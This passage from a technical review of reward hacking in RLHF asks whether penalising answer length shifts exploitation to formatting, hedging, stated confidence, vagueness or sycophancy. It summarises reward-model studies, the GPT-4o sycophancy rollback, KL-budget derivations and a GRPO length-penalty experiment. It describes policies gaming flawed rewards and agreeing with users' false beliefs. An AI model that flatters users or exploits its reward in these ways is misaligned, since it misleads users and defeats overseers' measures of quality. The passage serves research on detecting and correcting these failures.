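| GRM, fitted curve | 1,446 | 8.4 | 0.62 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| FsfairX, no length control | 1,612 | 7.9 | 0.24 | 18.6 | 11.6 |
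| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,346 | 6.7 | 0.24 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 1,289 | 6.2 | 0.20 | 14.2 | 11.0 |

Training without a length control increased bold text, and controlling for length reduced it again in all four cases. Paragraph breaks also fell. Both counts should have risen if the policies had been making up for lost length with formatting. The density of bold text rose in one case, GRM with the length penalty, but stayed about the same or fell slightly in the other three, so the lower counts mostly reflect shorter answers.

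Exclamation marks are the exception. With GRM, they rose from 0.50 per answer to 0.66 under the penalty and 0.62 under the fitted curve, which Shinoda and colleagues describe as an amplified bias. The increase is about one exclamation mark in every six to eight answers, reported without error bars, and a few answers with many exclamation marks could produce it. With FsfairX, the count stayed level or fell.

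The training pairs also make substitution a less likely explanation. Where the two answers in a GRM pair differed in exclamation marks, the preferred answer had more of them 67.6% of the time without a length control. The penalty lowered this to 59.0%, and the curve to 66.3%. So the length-controlled policies used more exclamation marks although their training data favoured them less. Short, chatty answers may contain more of them, or the increase may be noise.

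The OffsetBias reward model in the earlier table is the best evidence that exploits do move. Its developers retrained FsfairX on data meant to counter several biases, including length. The model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%, too large a change to attribute to chance with 200 pairs. A policy trained on it could well write more lists. However, because the retraining targeted several biases at once, we can't tell whether the correction for length caused the rise, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the reward model.

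Shinoda and colleagues didn't count lists or emojis. No one seems to have compared the use of either in policies trained with and without a length control yet.

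## Confidence, hedging and flattery

The wording of an answer can raise its reward even if its length and layout stay the same. Four features of wording are often confused. *Hedging* means expressing doubt about an answer. *Verbalized confidence* is the probability, given in words or numbers in a model's output, that its answer is correct. A *vague* answer makes broad claims without detail. *Sycophancy* covers both agreement at the expense of accuracy and *flattery*, or praise.

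Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that they think it's Sydney. (It's Canberra.)

| Feature | Example | What reward models tend to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra." | The same answer without the hedge |
| Verbalized confidence | "Canberra. Confidence: high." | Higher stated confidence |
| Vagueness | "The capital is a major centre of government and culture." | The vague answer, somewhat more often than not |
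| Sycophancy | "You're right, it's Sydney." | Correction on most prompts, agreement on a large minority |

### Hedging

Fein and colleagues tested hedging on the same five reward models they used for length, with four sets of questions covering arithmetic, reasoning and general knowledge. They wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that can answer the question should score the direct right answer highest, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer.

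All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, when they should have preferred the hedged one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct.

| Reward model | Prefers the hedged wrong answer | Same, after projection | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Same, after projection |
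|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The percentages are simple averages over the four question sets. The AllenAI model was an exception to the average pattern on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. The older model lost the least accuracy, but only because it was already close to guessing.

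The Skywork-Llama reward model usually scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version, even on questions it found hard. It did so 93% to 100% of the time on questions it ranked correctly, depending on the question set, and 87% to 100% of the time on questions it got wrong.

The hedged version is seven words longer, so a general preference for long answers can't explain any of the bias. It may start with the people who label preference data. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that these raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty, and Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

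Fein and colleagues removed the bias with the same projection they had used for length, this time computing the direction from hedged and direct answers. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected Skywork-Llama model preferred the direct version 59% to 74% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 23% to 51% of the time on the others, which is much closer to the desired behavior.

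The correction also carried over to ordinary answers, though the effect was modest. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the correction changed which answer a reward model preferred. They had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones.

All of this evidence concerns one stock phrase at the start of a one-line answer. Many real caveats are informative, such as a warning that a dose depends on the patient's weight, and a reward model may well score those differently.

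### Verbalized confidence

Unlike a hedge, which only signals doubt, a stated probability is a claim that someone can check. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be right.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) added numerical confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers and found that reward models gave higher scores to the versions with higher ratings. A policy trained on such a reward model could raise its score without adding words by stating a higher confidence rating.

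Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they recorded whether the reward model picked the right answer and which label it preferred for that answer. If the preference for high confidence reflected knowledge, the two would be strongly correlated. The correlation was highest for the Skywork-Llama model, at 0.35, and zero for the older model.

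Removing this bias was harder than removing the bias against hedging. Projecting out the directions for the three labels raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork-Llama model and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the AllenAI model. Removing only half of each direction avoided these drops. In those two models, the preference for high confidence apparently contained some information about which answers were right, and the full correction removed it.

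### Vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions about research on language processing, a subject where readers need specifics. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question so that it touched on many aspects without explaining any of them. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to go deeper into one aspect at about the same length.

In one example, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

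Reward models picked the vague version about 61% of the time. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Language models used as judges also favored vague answers much more than people did.

There are two reasons for caution. Three of the paper's authors served as the human raters, because the questions needed expertise that hired raters lacked, and they knew what the experiment was about. Also, the paper's example of a vague answer is a series of short labelled points, with headings such as "Data Utilization". The same reward models strongly favoured lists, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for structure.

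Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds training pairs designed to break the link between a feature and the label. They took existing preference pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make only the rejected answer vague. The new pairs train a reward model to prefer the better answer even when the worse one is vague. Adding a thousand of them lowered the rate at which reward models picked the vague version by 30 points and their disagreement with people by 23 points (95% interval 9 to 36).

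They also built such pairs for length, lists, jargon and sycophancy. Over all five features, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Training on pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together improved all three:

| Feature | Reward models pick it, before | After joint correction | People pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
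| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | – |

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct several features at once. It doesn't show whether exploits move to other features when only length is corrected, because Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report whether correcting length alone changed the preference for vagueness or agreement, and they didn't train a policy on the corrected reward models.

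### Why reward models can dislike hedging and like vagueness

These findings are consistent because hedging and vagueness are different things. "Exercise supports health" is vague but expresses no doubt, while "I'm not entirely sure, but I think exercise reduces visceral fat" expresses doubt about a specific claim. Fein and colleagues changed the amount of doubt and kept the claim fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the level of detail and didn't ask for any expression of doubt.

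Raters may mark an answer down when they notice it could be wrong, which could explain both results. A hedge draws their attention to that possibility, while a vague claim leaves them little to check. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to falsify. A broad claim made with complete assurance would then score highest, though neither team tested the two features together.

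On this evidence, hedging lowers the reward, so a policy trained to maximize reward should hedge less. It is therefore too simple to say that the gains moved to hedging once length stopped raising the reward. A length penalty would also discourage hedging, because caveats add words. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models write longer answers when they are uncertain, since they qualify and elaborate more. When length is rewarded, the added words offset part of the reward lost by including a caveat, and a length control removes this offset.

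Vagueness is a more plausible exploit for the policy to shift to when length is controlled. A vague answer needn't be longer than a specific one, so a length control would not remove its advantage. A researcher who only counted words like "perhaps" and "might" would miss this change, and could even report that the policy had become less evasive.

None of this rules out an increase in hedging. Under the covariance formula in the first section, hedges would become more common if they usually appeared in careful answers that scored well for other reasons. The stock-phrase experiments can't measure how often that happens.

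### Agreement with the user

Perez and colleagues drew attention to sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), which used language models to write large numbers of test questions. On some types of question, the models they tested agreed at high rates with whatever view the user had expressed, and preference models rewarded this agreement. Sycophancy also tends to increase with model size, according to the studies that Shapira and colleagues review.

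In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted people's choices.

The behaviour extends beyond matters of opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answer 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks.

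Newer reward models still favour agreement with the user in many cases. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly, added a line in which the user suggested an answer, and measured how often the reward model favoured that answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
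| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Skywork-Qwen 8B comes closest, but on questions it had answered correctly without a user's guess, a mistaken guess changes its choice almost a quarter of the time.

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias toward agreement differently. For each question where the user held a false belief, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average rewards. The endorsing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

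The difference in scores predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and rarer on the others. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than its supervised starting model.

That last result seems odd if the reward favours correction on most prompts. But as the first section explained, training can't shift a feature much unless it already varies among the starting model's answers. Training therefore has the most effect on prompts where the starting model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them. The result could be explained if the reward favours agreement more often on those prompts. PPO's answers can also differ from the ones Shapira and colleagues used to measure which response the reward favours.

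Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that each contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and paired each answer with a more agreeable version. People picked the more agreeable version about half the time, and reward models slightly less often. Language models acting as judges picked it 75% to 85% of the time.

Reward models and people disagreed on about 41% of the individual pairs, though they may look well matched here. This doesn't necessarily count against the reward models, because the three raters agreed with one another about as much as random choices would produce. On a measure that gives a unanimous vote 1 and a two-to-one vote 2/3, they averaged 74.1%, and choosing at random would average 75%. The raters also weren't the people who held the opinions, and someone who hears their own view endorsed might react quite differently.

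There is less evidence on pure praise. The rewriting prompt in this experiment called for agreement and for mirroring the user's language, and the paper's example also compliments the user's "insightful question". These pairs don't isolate the effect of the compliment.

### How raters' choices become a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when a preference for agreement among raters produces a reward for agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the relevant quantity is the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one:

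average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If raters' choices fit the model exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average whenever this quantity is positive.

A simple majority for agreement isn't enough to make the reward favour it, because a few pairs in which raters firmly reject a false claim can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer to hear it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreement there is dangerous. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

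Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and so using independent raters would make models less sycophantic.

One proposed correction penalizes answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt. The penalty is just large enough to make such agreement no more common than it was in the starting model. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, in KL divergence, of all policies that meet this condition. However, training needs a reliable detector of agreement with a false belief, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

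### Why sycophancy is harder to remove than hedging

The projection that worked for hedging did much worse on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues computed a direction from answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that didn't, and removed it. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, this lowered the rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 26% to 18%, averaged over the four question sets. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also lowered the rate of accepting helpful suggestions from 44% to 26%. For the AllenAI model, the rate of accepting helpful suggestions fell from 82% to 28%, and the model still accepted wrong suggestions about half the time.

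This is partly due to the design, because the direction represents agreement of any kind, right or wrong. A better direction might separate deference to a mistaken user from deference to a correct one. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training linear classifiers on the activations of the five reward models, but found no clean separation in any of them. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored 0.93 for hedging in Skywork-Qwen 8B, and removing one direction lowered its score to 0.56.

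In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), shifting a language model's activations away from sycophancy also reduced its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% with a neutral prompt. When the prompt imitated a casual chat with a friend, agreement fell by only 3%.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small network to predict from the reward model's activations which of two answers has an unwanted feature, and penalise the reward model when the predictions are correct. This may work better than using a single direction, because the network can detect patterns that a single direction would miss.

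A test of the correction added "Yes, you are right." to training answers, more often to the preferred ones. With the most heavily contaminated data, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7% when the phrase appeared in the worse answer, while the corrected model's fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%. But a fixed phrase is far easier to correct for than agreement with a user's mistaken belief, because agreement can take any wording and is sometimes correct.

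### The GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable and flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. In a May post, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

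This fits the research fairly well. Most newer reward models favour correction more often than agreement, so diluting such a reward could let sycophancy grow. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't link the episode to a length control in its explanation. The company described adding a reward for something users liked, whereas in bias substitution, flattery would rise because a reward for length was removed. OpenAI didn't publish the full reward, so it may have included a length adjustment, but there is no evidence that one caused the flattery. The remedy was also specific to sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that describes both the rollback and a training reward aimed directly at sycophancy.

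### Answers that endorse the user are shorter

Sycophancy could still be connected to length in a way that makes substitution possible. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts whose author other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Another language model had labelled about 39% of the answers as endorsing what the poster did.

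After adjusting for the model and the post, the endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters shorter, or about 20 words (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). The pattern held in six of the eight models. This makes sense because tactfully telling people they did something wrong takes more explaining than reassuring them.

A length penalty would then give endorsement a small advantage. The twenty-word gap is about 28 tokens, so the earlier example penalty of 0.01 per token would multiply the odds of an endorsing answer by about 1.3. That would raise the share of endorsing answers from 39% to 46% if nothing else differed. A larger penalty would raise it further.

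However, the association depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post. Their answers were only 15 characters shorter when this verdict excused the author, a difference that could be chance. The two measures agreed on just 72% of the answers. The verdict came from a different query, so it may not describe the longer answer well. But length could also have influenced the judge, for example if a short answer with no qualifications looked more like an endorsement.

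This measurement also doesn't establish how a length penalty would affect endorsement in training. The penalty would favor shorter answers among those a single model gives to the same post. The data contain only one answer per model for each post, so they can't show whether a model's endorsing answers are shorter than its others.

Other studies conflict on whether sycophancy and length rise together. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained models on warmer conversations and found that they became more sycophantic while their answers shrank from 877 to 734 characters. But Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that length and sycophancy exploits look nearly identical inside a reward model, and that a policy trained to use one also used the other more. If that link is typical, controlling length might reduce sycophancy.

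A length penalty probably affects some forms of sycophancy more than others. It should discourage opening with a compliment, since that adds words, but giving in to the user often saves words. In the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, described in a later section, a length penalty didn't reliably change how often the policy gave in when a user challenged its answer.

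## What "the next cheapest feature" would mean

The claim that training finds the next cheapest exploit once length is no longer rewarded is ambiguous. "Cheapest" could mean most rewarded, most common or easiest to learn. "Next" could describe an exploit that begins when another ends, or one that was already present but ranked second. The same experiment can support the claim under one reading and count against it under another.

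### Reward per unit of KL

A feature is *cheap* if exploiting it gains a lot of reward for each unit of KL divergence it costs.

Suppose a reward model adds the same bonus r to any answer with a list or with bold text, and adds it separately for each feature. If a share p of the starting model's answers has a feature, using it every time raises the average reward by r(1−p) and requires a KL divergence of at least −ln(p) from the starting model. In the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues trained, 27% of answers had lists at the start and 0.4% had bold text. Always using lists would require 1.3 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and gain 0.56r per nat. Always using bold text would require 5.5 nats and gain 0.18r per nat. Lists gain about three times as much per nat, only because the starting model already used them more.

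Other features, like length, vary by degree. If a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward rises by a for each unit of it, then raising its average by m gains a × m and costs m²/(2s²). The cost grows with the square of the distance, so the price per unit of reward depends on how far the policy has already moved. For a fixed KL budget K, the most reward this feature can yield is

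a × s × √(2K)

Features therefore rank by a × s, the reward per unit times how much the feature varies among the starting model's answers.

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no algorithm can raise reward by more than √(2σ²K) if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance σ². Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model. With heavier tails, this limit may not hold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, and a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so for now KL is a reasonable measure of how hard a gain in reward is to get.

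### Cheap, easy to find, and simple

Training may not find a given exploit, because PPO and GRPO learn only from answers that the policy samples. A feature present in 1% of answers appears in about 8% of GRPO groups of eight, while one present in 1 of every 100,000 answers appears in about 1 of every 12,500 groups. The formula for the ideal policy would still give answers with the rarer feature a high probability if their reward were high enough.

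Features that require only a small KL from the starting model tend to be easy to find. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning without any KL penalty still favours solutions close to the starting model when many solutions score equally well. In a small test, a network labelled images of digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy with a much smaller KL than supervised training on one arbitrary set of correct labels. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs. KL is therefore a sensible way to rank features by how easily training finds them, even where developers have switched the penalty off, although these tasks had right answers and no flawed reward model to exploit.

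A feature is simple if a short rule describes it, but a simple feature isn't always cheap. Opening every answer with "Quite" is very simple, but it would be expensive because ordinary answers almost never do it. A warm tone is hard to define, but it could be cheap because it varies a lot from answer to answer.

Simplicity matters more for what the reward model learns. Lamparth and colleagues compare bias substitution to supervised learning, where a network prevented from using one shortcut often relies more on another. That comparison fits retraining a reward model better than training a policy. It might describe the OffsetBias reward model, whose preference for lists grew after its developers trained it against several other biases.

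### Two features, worked through

Suppose the reward is 2 × length + 1 × formatting, with both features measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. If the starting answers follow a bell curve in both, the best policy moves the averages by

Σa/β

where a lists the reward weights, here 2 and 1, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances among the starting answers. The spread of the answers stays the same. (This is the covariance formula from the first section, which is exact here at any strength of optimisation.) The KL divergence is aᵀΣa/(2β²), or the variance of the reward divided by 2β².

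Now remove length from the reward and leave the weight on formatting at 1.

| What stays fixed | Correlation of length and formatting | Length, before → after | Formatting, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0 | 2.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| KL = 2 | 0 | 1.79 → 0 | 0.89 → 2.0 |
| Best-of-8 | 0 | 1.27 → 0 | 0.64 → 1.42 |
| β = 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 → −0.5 | 0 → 1.0 |
| β = 1 | +0.5 | 2.5 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.0 |

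In the top row, the exploit doesn't move to another feature. The policy stops writing longer answers, formats exactly as much as before, and ends up closer to the starting model, with KL falling from 2.5 to 0.5. Here, removing a feature from the reward does remove the pressure to exploit it, contrary to what Lamparth and colleagues write. Their argument also relies on the features being correlated. Correlation changes the result, though not always in the expected direction.

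### When the budget is fixed

If training always ends at the same KL, the movement that used to go into length has to go somewhere else. In the second row, formatting more than doubles even though its reward hasn't changed. At a fixed budget, the shift in a feature, in standard deviations, is

√(2K) × (correlation between the feature and the reward)

Removing length raises formatting's correlation with the reward from 0.45 to 1, because nothing else is left in the reward. Formatting would rise even if it were positively correlated with length. If that correlation were +0.5, formatting would rise from 1.51 to 2.0 at a KL of 2.

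Theorists write the problem with either a penalty or a cap on KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a cap, which it calls an information budget. Both versions reweight the starting answers exponentially. They differ only when someone changes the reward, because the penalty version fixes the penalty per unit of KL, while the cap version fixes the amount of KL.

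Some real training runs target a fixed KL. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β could end at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by up to 2% per update, to reach a chosen KL.

They also rescaled the reward model's outputs to have a variance of 1 on the starting model's answers. This is a sensible precaution, but it can unintentionally turn a fixed KL penalty into a fixed KL budget. In the example, formatting gets a weight of 0.45 if a developer rescales the original reward, and a weight of 1 if they remove length before rescaling. The KL at the optimum is 1/(2β²) in both cases.

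Lamparth and colleagues point out that PPO often has a similar step, which divides rewards by their current spread and so multiplies the effective KL penalty by that spread. A length control that shrinks the spread therefore weakens the penalty on everything else. But removing a feature can also widen the spread. In one of their examples, the feature had partly cancelled the others, and removing it raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2.0.

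Best-of-N also works much like a fixed budget, since it selects the highest-scoring sample regardless of the size of the rewards. With eight samples, formatting rises from 0.64 to 1.42 in the example. A researcher who tests a length control with best-of-N could see formatting increase, while a training run with a fixed β and the same reward model might show no change.

### When features trade off

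With β fixed, removing a weight a from length changes the average of another feature by

−(covariance with length) × a/β

Formatting's own reward doesn't appear in this formula, so a feature with no effect on the reward would shift just as much. In the row with a correlation of −0.5, the pull towards length had held formatting down at its starting level, and removing that pull lets formatting rise by 1. The feature that gains most is then the one that trades off most strongly against length, which needn't be the next cheapest.

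The same thing happens when a policy chooses between kinds of answer. Suppose the starting model gives short prose, long prose and short lists equally often, with rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and β is 1. The trained policy gives lists 24% of the time. If the reward for long prose drops to 0, that share rises to 58%. Long prose and lists are mutually exclusive, and their correlation in the starting model is −0.5.

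If formatting correlates positively with length, formatting falls when length is controlled. This is probably the more realistic case for lists and bold text, since formatted answers are usually longer. It fits the comparison by Shinoda and colleagues, in which bold text became less common under all four length controls. The previous section's expectation that a length control would discourage hedging and slightly favour endorsing the user comes from the same formula.

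Controlling too strongly for length moves formatting further in the same direction. If the weight on length goes from 2 to −1 instead of 0, formatting ends at 1.5 when the correlation is negative and 0.5 when it is positive.

One feature can also reduce the reward for adding another. For example, a reward model might give 2 points to any answer that is long *or* has a list, and nothing extra for both. If half the starting answers are long and half have lists, independently, then at β = 1 the policy uses lists 64% of the time. Retraining the reward model to give the points only for lists raises this to 88%, because under the first reward a long answer gained nothing by adding a list. Real reward models aren't linear, so they can have this kind of interaction, which a linear reward rules out.

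### Next in size

In the example with independent features and a KL of 2, a given amount of KL gains twice as much reward when put into length alone as when put into formatting alone. The optimal policy still shifts both features, with 1.6 nats in length and 0.4 in formatting, and gains 4.47 units of reward. Putting all 2 nats into length would gain only 4.0, because the first small shift in formatting adds almost no KL, while further shifts in length add much more by then. At the optimum, a little more KL gains the same amount of reward whichever feature it goes into.

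Smooth optimisation therefore exploits every rewarded feature at once, in proportion to its covariance with the reward. After length is removed from the reward, formatting is "next" only in the sense that it is now the largest remaining exploit. Earlier measurements would have shown that it was already elevated.

Exploits could still emerge one after another when the obstacle is discovering them, as with bold text, which was initially rare in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That experiment did not control for length.

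The freed KL budget can also go into better answers. Suppose true quality is a third independent feature with a weight of 1, and neither length nor formatting affects it. At a KL of 2, removing length then raises both quality and formatting from 0.82 to 1.41 standard deviations. An experimenter would report that the exploit had moved if they counted only bullet points, but would report a success if they measured only quality.

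### Names for the possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a control by comparing the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the edited one. They ask whether true quality changed, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed. In plainer names than theirs, the outcomes are:

| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
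|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

"No effect" refers to quality and the other features. The answers may well have become shorter.

The right-hand column counts a shift in *either* direction. In one of their simulations, removing a spurious feature lowered another spurious feature's average by 0.16 and true quality by 0.09. This counts as harmful substitution, even though the policy was using the second feature less than before. Quality fell because the removed feature had been correlated with quality, much as in overcorrection.

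This definition is useful for auditing a control, since any unplanned change may matter to users. But the label alone is not enough to show that training found a new proxy. That would require evidence that the control caused a rise in a feature the reward favours. The rise in stated confidence in their GRPO experiment, which the next section examines, is at least in the right direction.

Noise can also produce the label. Lamparth and colleagues' version for real experiments allows a margin of error for each feature but doesn't correct for checking many at once. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one would appear to shift 64% of the time even if nothing had changed. They accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

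The classification also depends on judging the feature to be spurious. If bulleted lists sometimes help the reader, a shift towards lists may not count as an exploit.

### How this differs from older definitions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic controller rewarded for average speed blocks the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves faster while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

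In the three-feature example, removing length improves the proxy by their measure, because the reward's correlation with quality rises from 0.41 to 0.71. But formatting still increases at a fixed KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues also judge hacking against the starting model, whereas the classification above judges substitution against ordinary RLHF. Suppose the starting model scores 10 on true quality, ordinary RLHF raises that to 14, and RLHF with a length control reaches only 12 while flattery increases. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, since 12 is still above 10. Under the classification above, it is harmful substitution, because the control lowered true quality by 2 points and flattery increased. A developer deciding whether to use the control needs the comparison with ordinary RLHF.

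An older result looks closer to the popular claim. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, all of which use up a limited resource. A robot optimises a proxy that omits some of these attributes. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource to raise an attribute in the proxy.

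This is migration under a fixed budget, but a KL penalty works differently. It discourages changing a feature in either direction, so a feature that the reward ignores stays where it was unless it is correlated with something the reward favours. In the top row of the example, length returns to its starting average and goes no lower. The omitted attributes in their model are also things people want, whereas a length control tries to omit something they don't. Their result is therefore a better warning about overcorrection when the extra length contained useful detail and brevity is itself rewarded.

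Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that repeatedly revising the proxy can keep improving the outcome, so correcting one bias after another may still help. They assume that the designer knows which attributes people care about most at each point, that the robot wastes none of the resource, and that the designer makes each revision before the robot has moved far. If a developer discovers a policy's flattery only after release, at least the last condition hasn't been met.

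## Experiments that penalise length and measure what else changes

The most direct way to test for substitution is to train the same model with and without a length control and compare other features of its answers. Shinoda and colleagues did this when they counted bold text, but few others have. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had been tested for how much confidence the trained policy expressed, and only one for how often it refused harmless requests. They therefore ran their own experiment with a length penalty, and its results are the strongest evidence so far that substitution happens in language models.

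### The GRPO experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The reward came from the Skywork-Llama 8B reward model of the earlier tables, minus a charge for length:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ × tokens/100

Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies, differing only in random seed, at each of three length-penalty settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, an extra hundred tokens lowered an answer's reward by 8 points. Training ran for 600 steps on ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, with β at 0.02. At each step, GRPO compared four answers to the same prompt, each at most 256 tokens long.

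They then tested all twelve policies and the starting model. To measure confidence, they asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it give its best answer and the probability that the answer was right. A Claude model checked the answers against the correct ones. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to check whether the policies had lost general ability. To measure sycophancy, they challenged each model's answers to 500 questions and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

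| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
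| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
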